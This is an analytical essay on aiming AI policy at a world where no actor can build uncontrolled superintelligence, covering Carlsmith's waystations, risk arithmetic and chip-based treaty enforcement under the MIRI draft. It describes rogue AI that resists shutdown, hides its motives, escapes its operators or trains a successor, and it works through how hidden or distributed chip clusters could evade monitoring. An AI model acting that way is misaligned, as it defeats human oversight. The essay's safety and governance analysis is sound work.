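# A world where no actor can build uncontrolled superintelligence as a planning target

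## What the target is and when it is met

The prevention target is a state of the world in which no company, government or other group can build a superintelligence that escapes human control. It belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could do great harm and how to prevent it. Many plans in that field aim for a final outcome, such as a civilisation that has machines that reliably do what people want and uses them well. The prevention target is more modest. Meeting it would remove one danger for as long as that state lasts, and leave the choice of a final outcome for later.

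That one-sentence definition is too vague to plan with because it doesn't specify which systems count, who counts as a group, how sure anyone needs to be that the target is met, or for how many years it must stay met.

### Superintelligence, loss of control, training and inference

The word "superintelligence" has a fairly settled meaning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses it for AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it as AI far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible, which excludes tic-tac-toe because a competent adult already plays it perfectly. His definition, from the first essay of a series on the alignment problem (roughly, how to get the benefits of such systems without losing control of them), includes systems that barely meet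 it as well as the most powerful ones possible.

Carlsmith says an AI system has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. It might resist shutdown, misrepresent its motives, escape from the computers meant to hold it, or gather resources without permission. Loss of control means that this happens on such a scale, and people fail so badly to correct it, that rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. Many systems with unrelated aims could bring this about without coordinating, even while fighting each other.

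An uncontrolled superintelligence is one that seeks or holds power in ways its developers and users did not intend and cannot correct. Carlsmith discusses a dictator who gives his army to an AI general, which invades a neighbour as he wished, and a doomsday cult that builds a system to destroy the world. Neither system has gone rogue, because each does what its makers intended. He also sets aside cases where people freely hand power to AI systems. A world could therefore meet the prevention target even if an obedient superintelligence served a tyrant. That world is also worth fearing, and preventing it requires a further goal.

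Nearly every proposal for reaching the target refers to training and inference. Training creates a model by using many chips to adjust its numerical parameters until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer customers or do research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, Gan (2026) points out that training and inference use the same chips, so a data centre built for one can serve the other. But a group that obtains a finished model doesn't need to train it, so a limit on training would not stop that group from running it.

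### Waystations

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) supplies most of the vocabulary for thinking about intermediate goals. A waystation is a milestone short of the final goal that can still serve as a main aim for present planning. Carlsmith considers a waystation good if reaching it clearly makes the rest of the path much easier.

He considers two outcomes acceptable. "Victory" means avoiding loss of control while gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases and much faster science. "Costly non-failure" means avoiding loss of control but giving up some of those benefits. He prefers victory but would accept costly non-failure if necessary.

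A world that meets the prevention target by building no superintelligence remains in costly non-failure, forgoing superintelligence's benefits, unless it gets the same benefits by other means, such as narrower AI tools. That is a reason to treat the target as a temporary stage that needs a next step. Carlsmith argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) that neither a global pause nor a world of tool-like AI is well suited to be permanent, because the restrictions would be hard to sustain and the lost benefits could themselves amount to a catastrophe.

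Solving the alignment problem would not by itself meet the target, because one laboratory's success would not prevent another from building a system it cannot control. Carlsmith counts the problem as solved once some actor has safe access to the main benefits of superintelligent agents. He says this could be true even while a rogue system is loose elsewhere or an incautious rival is still racing to build superintelligence.

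What decides whether a civilisation gets through? Carlsmith's toy model gives each developer a capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has built so far) and a safety range (the most powerful systems it can build safely). The task is to keep the frontier inside the range, and three "security factors" bear on it:

- Safety progress widens the range.
- Risk evaluation tracks where the frontier and the edge of the range lie, and forecasts where the next step will put them.
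- Capability restraint, the ability to slow, steer or stop development when safety requires it, holds the frontier back until the range has caught up.

The model is almost trivial with a single developer, but when there are many, each has its own frontier and range, and being careful does not protect a company from another's carelessness.

Capability restraint matters most for the prevention target. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, separates individual from collective restraint. A company with a lead can use that lead for safety work or drop out of the race without anyone's agreement, but neither choice binds its competitors. A world in which no actor can build uncontrolled superintelligence therefore needs collective restraint, through domestic law, treaties, coercion or some mixture of them.

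Several of the possible waystations on Carlsmith's list resemble the target. One is a global pause on frontier AI development. Another is a moratorium on particular kinds of AI, for which he cites Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre wants humanity to give up on systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build tools instead. The list also includes a safety-minded global coalition, and a standoff in which states restrain one another by sabotaging each other's projects. These are mostly arrangements that governments might set up. The prevention target is the condition that such arrangements would have to bring about, and Carlsmith does not state it in those words. The former British defence secretary Des Browne (2026), in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, comes nearer when he writes that it would serve no state for "any actor" to develop technology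 beyond everyone's control. That statement describes what states should want, but does not specify what would count as achieving it.

### Forbidden, absent, impossible

The target is met only when no actor can build uncontrolled superintelligence. It is not enough that a rule forbids actors to build it, or that no actor is currently building it.

Rules are the most visible of the three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China, would restrict the scale of AI training and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. It sets the training limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. The draft relies heavily on verification because the parties do not trust each other, and history gives them reason not to. Carlsmith recalls that the Soviet Union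 ran a huge state biological weapons research programme for years under a convention that banned it but had no effective means of checking compliance.

The target requires that no actor can build uncontrolled superintelligence, which is a stronger condition than nobody having built it yet. Carlsmith observes that humanity is currently avoiding the alignment problem, though perhaps not for much longer, because nobody has built superintelligent agents. This reflects only how far the research has got. A company that pauses by choice still has its chips, staff and code, and a new chief executive could resume the work.

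Deterrence can also keep governments from building uncontrolled superintelligence. In Gan's model, two countries agree to pause, and each pays for monitoring that might expose a secret advance by the other. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of catching it in time reaches about 32%. At that threshold, a rational government complies, but one that cheated anyway, because it misjudged the odds or because a reckless leader took over, would succeed about 68% of the time. Incentives make the agreement stable, but this is still far from a world in which cheating cannot succeed.

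The definition of inability should not depend on what anyone wants. An actor is unable to build uncontrolled superintelligence if a determined attempt, begun at any point in the period, would almost certainly fail, either because the actor lacks the means or because someone stops it.

### Which actors, and for how long

"No actor" covers more than the governments that would sign a treaty. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that every country would join voluntarily (North Korea is his example) and expects that some illicit projects could still plausibly go undetected. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about rogue actors as well as states. A workable list of actors has to include companies, secret programmes inside states that officially comply, criminal groups, and factions within a laboratory that can use its machines without permission.

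It is easy to leave the enforcer and escaped AI systems off the list of actors. Whoever runs the monitoring may well hold the world's largest stock of chips, so a scheme that exempts the enforcer would leave its best-equipped actor unchecked. An AI system that has already escaped its operators belongs on the list as much as any company does if it can direct the training of a stronger successor. The list also grows over time, because the computing needed for a given capability falls and smaller groups become able to reach it.

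Carlsmith distinguishes near-term safety, meaning no loss of control for roughly the first few decades after the first superintelligences, from permanent safety. His definition of solving alignment requires neither, and he is wary of seeking permanent safety because it seems to him like trying to control the future too much. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, sets a far more demanding standard, an "endgame" in which the risk of AI destroying humanity or its prospects stays negligible, either permanently or for as long as people need to think through what comes next. It says the expected time to failure should be several hundreds or thousands of years. Its reasoning is that any risk above negligible makes catastrophe almost certain given enough time.

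That reasoning holds if the yearly risk stays constant, but not if it falls fast enough. A risk that starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years adds up to about 13% over all future time, which is still terrible but far from certain. Whether a waystation must last for centuries therefore depends on what people do while they are in it, since it only needs to last until they reach something safer.

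Actual proposals cover much less time than centuries. Plan A, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. A co-author told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than one year. According to Gan's summary, the plan includes a full pause from 2035 to 2040. Carlsmith thinks a regime that governs computing could hold for at least a few years and possibly decently longer, but he sees the difficulty of policing research as a serious, potentially fatal barrier to pauses of several decades. Ten years is a reasonable working period for a waystation, though it is ambitious by Carlsmith's estimate and far shorter than Convergence Analysis wants.

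### The test

The target is met over a given period if, for every actor on the list and at every moment in the period, at least one of these conditions holds:

1. *The resource condition.* The resources the actor has outside monitoring are less than a dangerous system requires.
2. *The timing condition.* Detection time plus response time is shorter than breakout time, which is the time the actor needs from its first forbidden step to a dangerous system.
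3. *The control condition.* Whatever the actor builds stays under control.

Different actors can pass in different ways. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system requires 50,000 advanced chips running for a year. A criminal group with 500 smuggled chips passes on resources, whether or not anyone finds it. A government with a hidden cluster of 60,000 chips fails on resources and would need ten months to finish. If inspectors find the cluster after five months and other states can shut it down within three, the government passes on timing with two months to spare. If the inspectors take eight months, it fails on timing too. It could then pass only on the control condition, and a secret crash programme is unlikely to have good safety practices.

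Each condition depends on a quantity that is hard to determine. For resources, it is the minimum computing needed to build a superintelligence, which nobody knows. The allowance for unmonitored chips therefore has to be well below the best estimate of that minimum. Skilled researchers and unpublished methods also count as resources, and a stolen model can replace most of the work.

The timing depends on what counts as a response. Gan's model has the same basic form, in that the compliant country keeps its lead only if detection and response together take less time than its rival needs to catch up. But the response in that model is for the compliant country to restart its own programme, which protects its strategic position and leaves two programmes racing where there had been one. For the prevention target, a response counts only if it stops the violator. Gan's model also measures the time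 until the rival overtakes the frozen leader, whereas breakout time runs until the rival has a dangerous system, which may be later, or sooner if the leader froze when it was close to having one.

One of Gan's results still applies. A country can meet the timing requirement at the start of a pause and fail it later, even if nobody changes the rules. In Gan's illustrative calibration, installed computing keeps growing while both sides comply, and the time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the outset to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. If the parties decided at the start that detection within a year was good enough, catching a follower ten months after it began cheating at month 12 would meet that standard, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader. The parties therefore need to recalculate the catch-up time during the pause, not only on the day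 they sign.

The control condition lets an actor build superintelligence if the result remains correctable, so the target is not simply a ban. This condition depends most on judgement, because the actor or its inspectors must evaluate the risk and know beforehand that the system will stay under control. The condition also has to cover every later system the actor builds with its help. Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that a first, barely superintelligent system might report that it could not see how to build the next one safely. In that case, the actor passes only if it stops there or if one of the other conditions can stop it.

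It may be hard to tell from outside whether an actor passes or fails. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) names hardware proliferation, continued algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as likely ways for governments to lose the ability to restrain AI. Each of these would move actors from passing to failing, and hidden hardware could do so without any visible event. The paper adds that, because AI development is so poorly understood, it may be difficult or impossible to know when the point of no return arrives.

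### An illustration with twenty actors

Nobody can guarantee that every attempt to build uncontrolled superintelligence will fail, so the test has to use probabilities, and small ones compound. Gan gives the example of a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, which comes to about 11% over a year. The risk compounds across many actors in the same way.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that twenty actors each have an independent 1% chance per year of building an uncontrolled superintelligence. The probability that none of them builds one in the first year is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Over ten years, that probability falls to 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For a 90% chance that none builds one in ten years, each actor's chance would have to be no more than about 0.05% per year, or roughly one in 1,900.

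Probability that no actor succeeds within ten years:

| Number of actors | 1% a year each | 0.1% a year each | 0.05% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| 20 | 13% | 82% | 90% |
| 100 | below 0.01% | 37% | 61% |

The bottom row shows why small actors matter. An agreement that binds two great powers almost perfectly achieves little if cheaper methods put superintelligence within reach of a hundred other groups. The century-scale standard from Convergence Analysis is even stricter. An expected time to failure of 500 years allows a combined risk of 0.2% a year, or 0.01% for each of twenty actors.

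Treating the actors' chances as independent is fairly pessimistic. If all twenty could succeed only through the same breakthrough, in the same year, a 1% yearly chance of that breakthrough would give about a 90% chance of a safe decade, instead of 13%. It is optimistic, however, to assume that each actor's chance stays constant. If it starts at 0.05% a year and doubles every two years as requirements fall, the chance of a safe decade is about 47%, compared with 90% if it stays at 0.05%.

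An actor's yearly chance of building uncontrolled superintelligence is the chance that it makes an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Deterrence and persuasion make attempts less likely. The three conditions in the test concern the chance that an attempt succeeds, and how low that must be depends on the number of attempts. If twenty actors make one attempt a year among them, about 99 in every 100 attempts must fail to give a 90% chance that none succeeds over the decade. If they make one attempt in the whole decade, a 90% chance that it fails is enough. In Gan's example, monitoring that is just good enough to deter cheating would catch about one in three attempts in time.

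## Preventing dangerous systems compared with achieving good ones

The prevention target describes something that must not happen, while most other goals people propose for the arrival of superintelligence describe something to obtain, such as a safe machine or a wiser society. This difference affects who can agree to a plan, what it costs, and what people do once they reach the goal.

### Safe superintelligent help

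Carlsmith aims for some group of people to have safe access to the main benefits of a "minimal superintelligence", a system that only just meets the definition of superintelligence. To reach this goal, they must avoid loss of control, build superintelligent agents, and learn to get the agents' best work without the agents going rogue. Access only requires the ability to get these benefits, so the goal is met even if people could cure cancer with such a system but choose not to, or if a totalitarian government uses its obedient system mainly for harm.

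He does not plan much further. Far more powerful systems are probably possible, but he thinks people shouldn't work out now how to build all of them safely. Anyone with a safe minimal superintelligence can ask it how to build the next system, and it will do that work better than today's researchers. If its best effort finds no safe way, today's researchers wouldn't have found one either.

He cares most about what he calls transition benefits, meaning help with getting through the arrival of advanced AI, rather than benefits such as curing cancer. A superintelligence could check whether the next generation of systems is safe, help deal with reckless developers, improve coordination between governments, and advise on the ethical decisions that follow.

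Some of this help might come before superintelligence. Carlsmith sees a case for focusing on an earlier milestone, which is getting safe help from AI that is closer to human level, or that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. His main example is an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that works on making stronger systems safe. *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can radically improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions around it. Even these systems would probably be far better than people in some important areas, so their operators would already face part of the problem of controlling superintelligence.

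### Viatopia and existential security

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a much broader goal in *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026). He defines viatopia as an intermediate stage at which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He compares society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open.

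MacAskill argues against two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it. He thinks their record is bad enough to expect that our descendants would find our designs abhorrent too. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problem, then the next one. He thinks this fails when many huge problems arrive at once, because people then need some way to rank them, for example to decide whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

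His answer starts with what he calls societal primary goods, which a society would want whatever its members' aims. He suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that help a society steer well, including keeping its options open and having debates in which better arguments win over time. He calls the list provisional. Meeting the prevention target would achieve part of one item, low catastrophic risk, and perhaps help keep options open.

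Existential security is closer in form to the prevention target. The term comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it for a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". He defines existential risk as the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a permanent dystopia. A tyrant with an obedient superintelligence could therefore violate existential security without violating the prevention target.

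Existential security also covers dangers unrelated to AI. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, with AI contributing one in ten. On those figures, removing all the risk from AI would still leave a risk of about 7%.

It also has no end date. Ord thinks of humanity as having a risk budget for its entire future. In his example, which appears in *What is existential security?*, a summary of his idea, risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, leaving about a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord rejects zero risk as an aim because he thinks it is impossible and that pursuing it could backfire.

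Ord wants humanity to reach existential security and then begin a "long reflection", a period in which people work out what the best future would be. With this order, people can agree to avoid disaster before they agree on what to build. MacAskill treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia.

### Why aim only at prevention?

People with opposed values can share the goal of preventing uncontrolled superintelligence. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with digital minds and someone who wants a quiet life in a religious village would both lose everything if such a system were built, so both can support this goal without accepting the other's picture of a good future.

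People who agree that an outcome is bad can still disagree about how likely it is or how much to give up to avoid it. Carlsmith points out that an actor who thinks the alignment danger isn't real might prefer a world where everyone races to one where everyone slows down. He also thinks governments that doubt the danger could have other reasons to join a slowdown, such as fear that a rival will use AI to gain military supremacy. But a government with that fear also wants limits on obedient superintelligence, which the prevention target permits, so members of a broad coalition could still disagree about what to prevent.

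Viatopia is also meant for people with different aims, since everyone is supposed to want its primary goods. But it requires more agreement than preventing dangerous systems does. Two governments that both want to survive may have very different ideas about which arguments deserve to win.

A better reason to aim at prevention is that, unlike Carlsmith's goal, it can work before anyone knows how to control a superintelligence. If alignment turns out to be very hard, a civilisation that can stop development has some chance of surviving, while one whose only plan is to solve alignment in time has none. Carlsmith complains that people who oppose restraint while admitting that survival might require it are in effect planning to die if it does.

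How much prevention helps depends on how long people can sustain it. If solving alignment takes forty years and restraint fails after ten, prevention ends thirty years too early. If Carlsmith is right that no halt can be permanent, people can start prevention without a solution to alignment but may still need one eventually.

The remaining argument for a halt is that it keeps options open. People can lift a halt if they later decide it was a mistake, but they can't undo extinction. Waiting closes some options too, because people who might have lived to benefit from superintelligence die in the meantime, and another catastrophe may come first. A halt also preserves choices only if somebody remains able to make them, and whoever enforces it may become hard to remove.

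### The price of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is the ordinary mortality of people alive today. He argues that, from their point of view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

A stripped-down calculation shows what drives this conclusion. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence now, *r′* the chance if they wait a year, and *b* the chance that a given person dies of something else during that year. Assume that a safe superintelligence would remove the ordinary risk of death. The person's chance of surviving is 1 − *r* if developers proceed now and (1 − *b*)(1 − *r′*) if they wait. Waiting is better when

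*r* − *r′* > *b*(1 − *r′*).

Suppose a year of safety work would cut the risk from 20% to 18%. Carlsmith puts *b* at 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. Waiting is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, so the two-point cut is easily enough. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom uses 2.5%, based on an average of forty years left to live. That raises the threshold to about 2.05 points, and the two-point cut falls just short.

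For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, which lowers the threshold to about 0.08 points. He gives a lot of weight to future generations and concludes that, if everyone could coordinate perfectly, a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile, and potentially quite a bit longer.

Under the formula, if safety work stops making progress, *r* equals *r′* and waiting is never worthwhile, even when the chance of catastrophe is 99%. This is because the calculation assumes that, without superintelligence, death is eventually certain. That is roughly true of each living person, absent some other medical breakthrough, but a civilisation might lower its other risks by other means and survive.

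Bostrom presents his argument as incomplete. At the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he has left out the perspective of minimising existential risk, and in the paper's online discussion he adds that he wouldn't endorse the interests of existing people as the only standard. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The calculation is useful mainly for showing supporters of a halt that they need to say what will improve during it.

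The benefits lost by not building superintelligence may also be smaller than they appear. If slow laboratory experiments limit how quickly a cure can be found, AI that is only somewhat better than human scientists might find it nearly as fast as superintelligence would. Carlsmith accepts this possibility but expects safer tools to involve harder trade-offs than advocates such as Aguirre hope.

### Can safety without benefits last?

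Giving up transition benefits is a different kind of loss, because those benefits would make people safer. The world already has safety without the benefits of superintelligence, but the danger still looms, so Carlsmith asks whether any strategy of staying safe without them is sustainable.

The answer depends on what people can do during a halt. If they are not allowed to use advanced AI for safety research, they must rely on human alignment researchers, whom Carlsmith considers too scarce and slow for the harder versions of the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a ban, would use the time to make people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop it, create the enhanced people, and then wait for them to do the research. Copying human brains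 into software could produce much faster workers, but he thinks the technology is far off. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

A halt that allows AI to help with research might not need to last as long, but it would be harder to keep safe. The automated researchers would need large data centres and models not far below the dangerous level. Anyone who seized these would already be close to building a dangerous system, so breakout time would be short. The strictest halt makes breakout time longer but leaves people fewer ways to make the halt unnecessary.

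Carlsmith's question remains once someone has the benefits. A group with a safe superintelligence would have much better help, but it would still have to live with other developers and decide whether to build stronger systems.

### Planning for the worst case

The phrase "no actor" can lead people to plan around the hardest case they can imagine. Carlsmith gives an extreme example in which a sudden breakthrough lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence that can easily take over the world. Preventing this would require controlling every old phone on Earth. He warns that people who focus too much on such cases may end up promoting highly coercive and centralised global government.

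His alternative is to do whatever most improves the odds across the range of difficulty that people might face. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that alignment is extremely hard, and he wants plans that help in that case too.

An example with invented numbers shows why the warning matters. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the iPhone case is real, and that if it isn't, controls on data centres would work 95% of the time. Those controls alone would give about a 92% chance of success. Watching every phone as well could add at most three percentage points. If that surveillance had a 4% chance of producing a permanent tyranny, it would do more harm than good, assuming the tyranny would be about as bad as uncontrolled superintelligence.

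A planner can therefore accept the prevention target without promising to meet it in every conceivable world. But the argument for coercion gets stronger as the worst case gets more likely, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely it is.

### Positive goals and the careless rival

Suppose a careful company needs five years to build a superintelligence it can control, while a careless rival needs three to build one it can't. However good its research is, the careful company fails unless something delays the rival by more than two years, so its positive goal depends on prevention.

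Carlsmith's definitions already include some of this. He counts alignment as solved only if nobody has caused a loss of control by the time the first group succeeds, so careful groups' safety methods must have been fast enough, and used few enough resources, for those groups to stay competitive until then. But he says that solving alignment in this sense is "very much not enough" to avoid loss of control afterwards, even in the near term. The successful group might, for instance, hold too small a share of the world's power to stop others.

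He leaves this out of the definition partly to keep his essays on technical questions. He also finds some ways of stabilising the world frightening in themselves, because they rely on a lot of top-down control. In the introduction to his series, *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he says the world is not clearly on track to have the mechanisms or political will to halt AI development if efforts at control are failing.

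Someone who prefers a positive goal could reply that achieving one takes much less prevention than the full target. The careful company has to hold off one rival for two years, rather than every actor for a decade, and can then use its own superintelligence to help with the rest. The argument is fair if the company knows who its rivals are and how far along they are. It is weaker if a secret project is ahead, or if the company's new system concludes that only coercion will stop the others.

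| Target | What it achieves | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention target | No actor can build a superintelligence that escapes control | Gaining the benefits, stopping misuse of obedient systems, and finding a safe next step |
| Safe help from AI short of superintelligence | Much faster work on safety and coordination | Controlling superintelligence itself and stopping careless developers |
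| Safe access to a minimal superintelligence | One group can use superintelligent help | Stopping other groups, using the help well, and controlling stronger systems |
| Existential security | Risk from all sources stays low | Deciding what kind of future to build |
| Viatopia | Society can steer towards a near-best future | Choosing that future and reaching it |

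## Controlling the chips used to train AI

Most plans to halt dangerous AI development start with computing hardware, because it is the easiest ingredient to count. Researchers can carry a training method across a border in their heads, and anyone can copy a dataset onto a drive. But training a frontier model, one among the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. If superintelligence takes at least as many chips, an actor without them can't build it.

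### Who makes the chips and who has them

Very few companies can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the chips' finest features. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Nvidia has designed most AI chips, but its rivals are growing. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. A new designer doesn't make monitoring much harder if it depends on the same factories.

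China is building a separate supply chain, which is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies held roughly 71% of the total at the end of 2025. An inspectorate could therefore cover most AI chips by working with these five companies, and would spend most of its effort on the rest.

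### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would have the United States and China form an Executive Council, which other countries could later join. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either country could therefore stop the other from loosening the rules, but could also block a tightening that the other thought urgent.

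The training rules depend on the size of the run:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computing involved. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
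- Further training of a model that predates the agreement is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

The last rule exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and had published the parameters of many of them. Governments can't recall the published models, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them much.

The chip rules use the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as a unit of computing speed. Within 120 days, each government must find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared facility open to inspectors. The government must update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moves a chip. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Large data centres can stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to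 send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

Inspectors would also follow each new chip from the factory to its place in a declared facility. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could cap annual production too, so that no country could build up a huge stock, leave the agreement and race ahead.

Old chips are still worth finding because, as the MIRI draft points out, the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, whatever their share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of new computing power sold doubles every nine months, so a cluster hidden in 2025 becomes a smaller part of the world's stock every year, but it can still train as large a model as before.

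### Why sixteen chips?

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve half their top speed. Sixteen of them then perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, about four years.

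The limit of sixteen therefore does little to enforce the lower threshold. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could cross it every two weeks without reporting anything. The limit protects the upper threshold much better, because crossing it with such a cluster would take years.

Lower-precision arithmetic shortens these times. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the numbers have half as many bits, and that major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers. MIRI's own figures, which assume 8-bit training, are 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. With newer chips that can use 4-bit numbers, the same rule of thumb gives about four days and one year.

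Under the draft's counting rule, each 8-bit operation counts as a full operation, so a developer can't halve the reported total by switching to 8-bit. But a violator who ignores the law still gets more operations out of the same chips by using 8-bit operations. How much this improves the model depends on how well it learns from less precise numbers.

Larger illegal clusters are a bigger worry. The times below assume 16-bit arithmetic at half of top speed, and 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve them. The last column is for a training run the size of Grok 4's, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known.

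| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 4 months |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could break the training ban in just over three weeks. To enforce the ban, governments must find clusters far smaller than anything a frontier company would use.

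MIRI's proposal sets the limit at sixteen chips, rather than one or two, partly because few individuals own that many (sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) and partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. The proposal says the limit might have to fall to eight. The number is a compromise between safety and what inspectors could manage, and nobody has shown that clusters become dangerous just above sixteen chips.

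A violator might also spread chips across several buildings. Ten groups of sixteen chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months if they worked together perfectly, though slow connections between them would make it take longer. The draft treats chips that share a workload as one cluster wherever they are, and it limits a cluster's total memory to make this kind of training harder. These rules determine whether the arrangement is legal, but enforcing them still depends on someone detecting it.

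### Comparing the limits with existing AI

The upper threshold is low by present standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit, and newer runs may be larger still. MIRI's proposal sets the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The low limit is also meant to leave a margin for better training methods, which let developers do more with the same computing. Existing models could keep running under the proposal.

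The contrast with current data centres is even greater. Epoch AI estimated that the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. On the assumptions above, it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 48 minutes and match Grok 4's training run in 17 days. Epoch AI now ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the world's largest site.

Any agreement that lets large data centres survive has a serious weakness. A government that expels the inspectors already has the machines, so its breakout time may be short. If countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The MIRI draft acknowledges this weakness but lets countries keep the chips because people would lose the use of existing AI without them. It relies on other states to act quickly if someone breaks the agreement.

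An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had the same upper limit as the MIRI draft but much weaker means of enforcing it. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate training above 10²¹, with a review at least once a year. Governments would report their own large concentrations of hardware and negotiate later over an agency to check them. It had no equivalent of the sixteen-chip rule. It was stricter than the MIRI draft in one respect, because it also banned possessing and using models above the limit.

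Aguirre's plan and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others, set the ban much higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and require licences above 10²⁵. Grok 4 would be legal under either plan with a licence. The highest proposed limit is a thousand times the lowest, which shows how little anyone knows about where the danger starts.

### Three ways to fail

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, provide a useful way to check such plans for holes. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on dangers to humanity's survival, and they start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. That gives enforcers three jobs:

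- *Preventing uncontrolled acquisition* means making sure that new chips go to monitored facilities.
- *Detecting hidden capacity* means finding the chips that already exist elsewhere.
- *Preventing escape from control* means making sure that nobody uses a monitored facility for forbidden work.

As the computing needed for a dangerous system falls, a policy that can detect a warehouse full of chips may fail to detect a single rack. The "enforcement breaking point" is the cluster size at which a policy stops working.

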